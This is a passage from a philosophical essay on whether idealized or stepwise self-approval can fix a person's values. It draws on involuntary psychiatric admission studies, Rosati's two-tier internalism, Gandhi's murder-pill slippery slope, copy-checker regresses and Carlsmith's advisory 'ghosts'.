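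Patients who later approve of their involuntary admission might do so because they have recovered. The laws that permit such admissions assume that severe illness can prevent people from recognizing that they need care. If that assumption is right, a patient who later approves may be seeing her situation more clearly, as Alfred would if he learned what Doggo was.

But she may also be grateful to a kind nurse, or glad of how things turned out, and as Harman's example of the parents shows, such gladness can be reasonable even when the original choice was wrong. The interviewers asked about the admission, not the compulsion, so a patient could sincerely answer 9 and still think that nobody should have forced her. *Experiences of coercion amongst involuntary mental health care users in KwaZulu-Natal*, a study of two South African hospitals, measured some of these attitudes separately. At discharge,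 two thirds of the patients recognized that they had needed to be in hospital, but only a little over a third said they were pleased about the admission. Patients with good insight were more likely to be pleased. But psychiatrists usually count accepting one's need for treatment as part of insight, which may partly explain the correlation.

Pressure may also explain some of the approval. Half of the European patients were still in hospital after a month, and some may have thought it unwise to criticize the people who would decide when they went home. Under Williams's critical theory principle, we should discount approval produced this way. But the comparison between countries doesn't suggest that pressure explains most of it. At the Italian site, only 5 per cent of patients were still in hospital after a month, and 71 per cent approved of their admission. At the Lithuanian site, 81 per cent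 were still there and 39 per cent approved. The sites differed in many other ways, so this is only weak evidence.

Whether patients later approve of their admission seems to depend a little on how the hospital treated them. *Use of Coercive Measures during Involuntary Psychiatric Admission and Treatment Outcomes*, which covers ten European countries and may include some of the same patients, reports that 58 per cent of patients whom staff had forcibly medicated approved of their admission three months later, compared with 65 per cent of the others. This could mean that patients were judging what had happened to them and not just accepting it, but staff may also have used force mainly on those who objected most from the start.

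If a patient's approval of her involuntary admission is attributed to recovery and her disapproval to continuing illness, no answer she gives can count against the hospital. Linstow and Urfer-Parnas (2025), in *Involuntary hospitalization for purpose of treatment*, asked nine Danish patients with schizophrenia how they would react to another person in the condition described in their own medical charts. This question is more useful, though nine interviews can't show how common any answer is. A patient who is glad about her own admission but would leave a stranger in that condition alone is probably glad of how her life has gone since, rather than endorsing the procedure. Another patient might still be angry about her own admission and yet want a doctor to admit the stranger.

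## Can the test be strengthened enough to fix values?

The psychiatric patients, like the monk, judged a process after it had acted on them. Most ways of strengthening self-ratification change who judges the process, or when. An idealizing subjectivist could ask the person before the process begins, ask her again at every stage, appoint others to check her reasoning, or compare people who have been through many different procedures.

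### Asking the person beforehand

In *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), the philosopher Connie Rosati starts from a choice like the undecided man's. A woman may have to choose between a religious life and a secular one, or between business and the arts. She will come to value some of what her chosen life contains, so the people she might become will disagree about which life was worth choosing. Some philosophers hope that a fully informed version of her could compare all the lives and say which is best for her. Rosati is sceptical, because people respond to information differently depending on their temperament and abilities. A version of her changed enough to appreciate every life from the inside might have preferences that no longer matter to the woman who has to choose.

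In "Internalism and the Good for a Person" (*Ethics*, 1996), Rosati defended a view she called two-tier internalism. Internalism here is the view that nothing can be good for a person unless she is capable of caring about it. Let C be some set of improved conditions, such as being well informed. On Rosati's version, something can be good for a person only if:

1. in C, thinking about her actual life as someone about to live it, she would care about that thing for her actual self; and
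2. under ordinary optimal conditions, she would care about what she would want for herself in C.

In ordinary optimal conditions, which people can normally reach, a person is awake, sober and calm, and isn't overlooking information she could easily get. The second requirement therefore gives the present self, at least under these conditions, a say in which idealization counts. Rosati says a person's good must meet both requirements, but doesn't claim that meeting them makes something good. An idealizing subjectivist who wants to fix a person's values has to go further and let that person's calm, sober judgement select the procedure.

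Rosati's second requirement restores the connection with present concerns that Carlsmith found missing, by adding a row to the undecided man's table of scores for the man as he is now. If he doesn't care what he would think after a year of drill, the soldier's 80 points for the academy don't count. The requirement also excludes the brainwasher, since hardly anyone in a normal state of mind cares what she would want after being brainwashed.

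The man may find it hard to fill in his own row. Some people who think about idealization imagine a moral parliament, whose members each argue for a different moral outlook. Carlsmith suggests that the kind of parliament a person would set up might depend on the weather, what he had for breakfast or the order in which he had read certain books. Asking the man which choice of parliament best represents him doesn't help if his answer also depends on such things.

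Even when a man has settled opinions about how to reflect, it isn't obvious why they should overrule his other attitudes, as Harriet's conflict showed. His wish to be consistent, for example, might require him to give up several things he loves. (Carlsmith thinks there is more to say in favour of consistency, though he doesn't say it.)

Opinions about reflection can also be wrong, and Rosati's ordinary optimal conditions correct only the ones that a calm and attentive person would drop. In practice, people revise such opinions in light of everything else they care about. Many philosophers favour reflective equilibrium, which means adjusting general principles and particular judgements until they fit together. Someone who favours one version of it may discover that it would make her abandon something she cherishes. She can then conclude that this version is flawed, unless her earlier opinion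 of it has already settled the matter.

She may also be unable to understand the person whose authority she has to assess. Carlsmith thinks that anyone with full information would be more like a god than a human being, and he imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This larger Carlsmith's ideal world is full of light bouncing between tiny mirrored machines, which compute something the ordinary Carlsmith has no concept of. The larger Carlsmith says it is a bit like happiness, though probably not conscious, and that creating a world of contented puppies instead would be a ridiculous mistake. The ordinary Carlsmith can see the appeal of the puppy world, and he knows he would change his mind if he became the larger Carlsmith, but he can't tell whether the process that produced the larger Carlsmith has gone wrong.

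### Small steps

A person who can't assess a galaxy-sized mind can probably assess a version of herself who has slept more and knows a few more facts. A reader of Carlsmith's essay, apparently the AI researcher Paul Christiano, proposed avoiding arbitrary self-ratifying procedures by "taking little baby steps each of which ratifies the next". In this stepwise ratification, the person approves a small improvement and undergoes it, and the slightly improved person then decides about the next one.

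Because she approves of each step before she takes it, that step can't have produced her approval. The brainwasher can no longer pass the test by turning her into a paperclip maximizer in one step and getting her approval afterward. But earlier steps have shaped the person who approves of later ones.

Suppose a woman gives her family's interests 90 per cent of the weight in her decisions and everyone else's 10 per cent. She begins a long course of reading and discussion. At each stage she learns something, and her family's share falls by 2 percentage points. She is always willing to become anyone whose family share is within 5 points of her current one, since she would be better informed and otherwise much the same.

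| After stage (all numbers invented) | Family's share | Does the previous self approve? | Would the original self approve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 86% | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 84% | Yes | No |
| 20 | 50% | Yes | No |
| 40 | 10% | Yes | No |

After forty stages the two shares have changed places, and she has approved of every stage. Making the stages smaller doesn't prevent this. If each one lowered her family's share by a tenth of a point, the same change would take eight hundred stages. This can happen because approval doesn't carry over. She approves of her successor, who approves of the next one, but she need not approve of that one herself.

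If her original self has to approve of every stage, change stops after the second stage, at 86 per cent. But this veto protects any starting point equally well. If a man began by giving 90 per cent of the weight to the interests of his own race, it would stop his improvement at 86 per cent too. Neither the numbers nor the woman's approval of each stage shows whether she is neglecting her family or learning to care about strangers.

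Alexander's *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012) describes the same pattern with a less ambiguous ending. Someone offers Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that makes him 1 per cent less reluctant to murder. He would still be very unlikely to kill anyone, and he could give the money to charity, so he accepts. Then he gets the same offer again. The original Gandhi might be content to stop after five pills, but the Gandhi who decides about the sixth is already 5 per cent less reluctant to murder. If each Gandhi is comfortable with successors up to 5 per cent more murderous than himself, the last of them goes on a killing rampage in Delhi.

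Gandhi could refuse the first pill because he foresees the last, but Alexander finds this odd too, since one pill would do almost no harm. He suggests a Schelling fence, an arbitrary line that Gandhi commits in advance not to cross. Gandhi could swear to take only five pills, or give his most valuable possessions to a friend who will destroy them if he takes more. After five pills, Gandhi will wish he had set the fence at ten.

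A fence works for Gandhi because he knows what the pills do and doesn't need them to learn anything. The woman's case is harder because the knowledge itself may change her. If she could get the same knowledge from a course that left her family's share alone, she would prefer that course, and a test that required her to rank each stage above its rivals would stop the drift. Otherwise, she has to decide how much change to allow without yet knowing the things that would change her, so the decision again depends on her present attitudes. Restrictions on how her values may change, such as Mele's rule against bypassing a person's judgement, would exclude some stages however small the change, but perhaps none of hers.

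The commenter who proposed baby steps thought that judging things by what an idealized self would say is a useful rule of thumb but doesn't really work as a definition of goodness. People busy fending off catastrophes or fighting one another are badly placed to work out what is good, and might sensibly leave the question to versions of themselves without those troubles. The commenter expected the hard questions about which kinds of idealization are best to return once a few steps had dealt with the most urgent problems. Even the early steps involve value judgements, because a person's desires conflict and a step may strengthen some against others.

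Indirect normativity, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a related idea, means giving an AI system a goal by specifying a process for working out what is valuable instead of listing valuable things. *A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) is similarly modest about its version. Christiano claims that it would not obviously have terrible consequences, but he doesn't consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

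That may be enough for someone deciding whom to trust. The woman can reasonably let a better-rested self decide what she should read next. An idealizing subjectivist who says that the woman's values are whatever she holds after forty approved stages makes a much stronger claim, which the approvals don't support.

### Checks on the checks

Carlsmith also considers a more cautious scheme, in which what is valuable for him is what he would want if ten copies of him thought about it for a thousand years. The copies may take a step of reasoning only if another ten copies would endorse it after thinking about that step for a thousand years.

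Extra checkers help most when the right answer doesn't depend on what the checkers think. Suppose someone checking a long calculation has a 30 per cent chance of missing a mistake. If ten such people check it independently, the chance that they all miss it is 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million. Ten copies of one person help much less, because they tend to overlook the same mistakes. If they always do, the chance stays at 30 per cent.

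The egoist novel example shows how this affects values. If the novel would convert the altruist, it would also convert ten copies of her who read it. Copies who had not read it could object to the change in the others, but their objections would be based on the values she already has.

Another reader of Carlsmith's essay suggested sending some copies into a locked room to pursue a risky line of thought. A supervising copy would read their conclusion only if they all passed a lie-detector test in which they denied having come across any dangerous ideas. This would catch copies who knew something had led them astray and wanted to hide it. But the newly converted egoists would pass, because they would sincerely believe the novel had done them good.

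It is also hard to say how many checkers are enough. Carlsmith asks why he should use ten copies and not a hundred, or a thousand years and not a billion. The checkers could make mistakes, so their reasoning seems to need checking too. If every copy takes a single step and every step needs ten checkers, the original ten copies need a hundred checkers, who need a thousand, and so on. Carlsmith calls this the problem of arbitrary non-idealization. Wherever he stops, he can describe a more careful procedure, and he wonders why the less careful one should define what is valuable for him.

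An engineer checking a bridge can stop when the remaining risk is too small to justify another week of work. Carlsmith can't appeal to the work that more checking would take, because his procedure is imaginary and takes none. He also can't easily say that the remaining risk is small, because if the procedure's result determines what is valuable, it isn't clear what the result could be wrong about.

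Even if ten copies define what is valuable for him, so that a hundred copies can't correct them, the ten could still conclude that a hundred would be a better authority. Their procedure would then undermine itself. If they are satisfied with ten, the procedure passes the test, but so do many other procedures.

The regress would be fairly harmless if adding more copies and more time eventually stopped making a difference. Carlsmith mentions this hope, and points out that one would still have to say what sort of procedure to extend without limit. An invented case shows why this matters. Suppose that long thought makes a woman value solitude, while arguing with more copies of herself makes her value company. After t years with c copies, the share of her concern that she gives to solitude is

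t / (t + c)

With ten copies, this approaches 1 as the number of years grows. If she fixes the time at a thousand years and keeps adding copies, it approaches 0. If the number of copies always equals the number of years, it stays at one half. Each sequence converges, but each gives a different answer to the question of what she would value after unlimited reflection.

Perhaps idealizing subjectivists don't need an exact stopping point. Carlsmith has some sympathy with this reply, and observes that there are bald people even though nobody can say exactly who qualifies. A town can arbitrarily set its speed limit at 30 miles an hour rather than 29 because little depends on the difference. A vague definition of idealization would be tolerable for the same reason only if the procedures it might refer to gave similar results.

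### Agreement between procedures

Path dependence makes such similarity hard to rely on, because the order of a person's experiences can affect her values. The altruist might be immune to the egoist novel if she had first read a good memoir of a famine, but if she reads the novel first, the memoir may bore her. She ends up having read both books either way, so requiring full information doesn't determine which result counts. Carlsmith treats the extent of path dependence as an empirical question and guesses that people's conclusions would be fairly sensitive to where they began.

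An idealizing subjectivist could respond by counting only the values that different procedures agree on. She can't include every self-ratifying procedure, because a brainwasher could always produce someone who endorses the brainwashing and disagrees with the rest.

She therefore has to restrict the set of procedures. She might admit only those that the person would accept beforehand, that move in small steps, and that don't bypass the person's judgement. None of these conditions can fix anyone's values alone, but they are more useful for deciding which procedures to admit. If the admitted procedures agree on something, the exact boundary of the set often won't matter.

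Carlsmith's example of Denny, who is choosing between spending $10,000 on a grand piano and donating it to a malaria charity, illustrates how much such agreement could settle. Suppose that three procedures meet the conditions and that Denny has a third option for the money.

| Denny after a year (invented) | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| visiting clinics | Charity | Piano | Bricks to eat |
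| studying music | Piano | Charity | Bricks to eat |
| reading moral philosophy | Charity | Piano | Bricks to eat |

If one option is better for Denny than another only when every admitted self prefers it, then the charity and the piano are both better than the bricks. This makes buying the bricks a mistake by a standard that is more than his present opinion. Carlsmith compares this to people who can't agree on a voting procedure but unanimously reject one that would ruin them all. But Denny, who was never tempted by the bricks, wanted to know whether to buy the piano, and his possible selves disagree about that.

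A majority of the procedures favour the charity, but majorities depend on how one counts procedures. Suppose a year of piano lessons and a year of violin lessons count separately from the year of studying music. If both lead Denny to prefer the piano, the piano wins by three to two. Requiring unanimity avoids this problem, because adding another procedure with the same result changes nothing, but it also lets a single eccentric procedure remove any point of agreement. A larger set of procedures therefore tends to yield fewer conclusions, while the additional conclusions from a smaller set depend on which procedures were included.

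Procedures can also agree because of something they all share. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay pointed out that people who imagine ideal reflection often pause the rest of the world. Nobody in the procedure is poor or ill, and no injustice gets worse while they think. A person reflecting under those conditions might come to see herself as someone who keeps plans for a future utopia from going wrong, whereas in an emergency she might have become someone who fights present injustices. The commenter left open whether this change would be for the better. If every admitted procedure included the pause, they could all agree for that reason.

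Some people think that everyone should bet on convergence anyway and defer to the outcome of a careful procedure. They argue that if all such procedures would lead to the same values, someone who clings to her current convictions may miss out on something important. If they wouldn't, the outcomes all have equal standing, so she loses nothing by deferring to one of them.

Lukas Gloor, replying to Carlsmith, argues that this is sound advice only for people whose values are still largely undefined. If the procedures diverge and someone with firm convictions defers to one of them, she may give up a cause she thought worth fighting for in exchange for a fairly arbitrary result. Gloor thinks she would lose the same kind of thing that convergence offers. People find convergence attractive because they want to reflect as well as they can and feel drawn to certain goals at the end, and she has already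 done both.

A little algebra shows where the betting argument goes wrong. Let p be her probability that the procedures converge, g what she would gain by deferring if they do, and l what she would lose by deferring if they don't. Deferring is worthwhile when

pg > (1 − p)l

The argument for always betting on convergence assumes that l is zero, in which case any positive p and g justify the bet. If g is 10 and l is 5, p has to exceed one third. If g is still 10 but her convictions matter so much to her that l is 40, p has to exceed 0.8.

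Gloor seems right about this, but his reply protects foolish convictions as well as admirable ones. A fanatic will set l very high and p very low, and conclude that he has little reason to think further. Gloor limits his claim to people who aren't making an easily identifiable mistake, but the fanatic will believe he isn't making one. Gloor also suggests a compromise in which people fill in the unsettled parts of their values using conservative procedures, which they are fairly confident won't change them drastically, without risking the rest. Carlsmith thought such caution might be reasonable for nearly everyone, including people who are very unsure of their values.

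### Choosing whom to heed

Carlsmith doesn't think any of these proposals yields a standard with the authority that realists attribute to objective value. He suggests that a person has to choose which hypothetical selves to listen to and how much weight to give them, and that no procedure has authority over her until she gives it some.

He reaches this view partly by imagining an idealizing subjectivist who never makes such choices. Suppose you should do whatever you would do with full information, and you now have full information. If you ask what you should do, the answer is whatever you would do in your current situation, which is what you were trying to find out. At some point you have to act without first looking up what you would do. Carlsmith borrows a distinction between passive and active ethics from the philosopher Ruth Chang. A passive agent treats every choice as an attempt to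 match an existing standard. Carlsmith thinks subjectivists need some choices that create a standard, and that this makes their position closer to existentialism than they usually admit.

On this view, hypothetical selves become advisers. Carlsmith often imagines a ghost of himself who can travel anywhere in space and time and see other people's lives as vividly as his own. He finds the ghost easier to trust because it is not much cleverer than he is, and he would be inclined to listen if it told him not to do something. He then imagines the ghost making copies, inviting other people in, altering minds and building a civilization. He would readily defer to its early conclusions. As the ghosts became harder to understand, he would still wish them well but be less sure that their values had anything to do with his.

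A friend of Carlsmith's was distressed by the thought that his idealized self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith replied that the friend could reject such a self even if every idealization procedure produced it. What the friend would become under certain conditions is one more fact about the world, and he still has to decide how to respond to it.

This leaves room for factual mistakes like Alfred's about Doggo. Harriet, by contrast, may still side against her sadistic desire, but she can't defend that decision by saying it correctly reflects what she valued all along.

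One objection is that her choice then looks arbitrary. If no standard makes it correct to heed one self and ignore another, she seems to be like a donkey standing between two identical bales of hay, with no reason to prefer either. Carlsmith says he has no worked-out answer, but he points out that people aren't indifferent about the kind of choice he means, whereas the donkey is. A reader asked why the choice must be non-arbitrary, since everyone starts from desires and instincts that nobody chose. Carlsmith granted that some arbitrariness may be unavoidable, but he still wanted to explain why choosing a career feels so different from picking a bale, even to someone who thinks neither choice has a right answer.

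The absence of indifference can't be all that keeps a choice from being arbitrary. A man who joins a monastery an hour after hearing a brilliant sermon is far from indifferent, but his choice may still be a whim. A choice is arbitrary in one sense if the person has no reasons for it, and in another if her reasons eventually rest on attitudes for which she has no further reason. Most of the choices Carlsmith has in mind aren't arbitrary in the first sense. Denny, for example, can say that several people's lives matter more than a piano. His choice is arbitrary in the second sense, but so is every evaluation if subjectivism is true, so this is hardly a special weakness of Carlsmith's proposal.

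A more serious problem is that the choice doesn't bind anyone. Denny may decide on Monday to heed the self who would give the money away, then decide on Friday, when the payment is due, to heed the musician. Cohen's complaint about laws that people can repeal applies here too. Carlsmith can say that Denny is inconsistent, and that he is making a mistake if he cares about keeping his resolutions. If Denny doesn't care, Carlsmith has no further standard by which Friday's choice is worse than Monday's.

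Another reader remarked that no one can choose among the ghosts as advisers from a neutral point infinitely far from them, and that a person has to accept her own contingency as well as her freedom. Carlsmith answered that taking responsibility for the decision is different from demanding that some set of ghosts has already settled it, and that he had not meant the ghosts to solve the problem of divergence.

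This is probably an improvement for the altruist with the unread novel. She knew that the book would convert her but not what followed from that. If Carlsmith is right, nothing followed until she decided how much her converted self's opinion should count. She can leave the book unread because she cares about other people, without having to prove that reading it would be a kind of brainwashing. The undecided man gets less help, because if he has no strong feelings about the monastery or the academy, he learns nothing new from being told that the choice is his.
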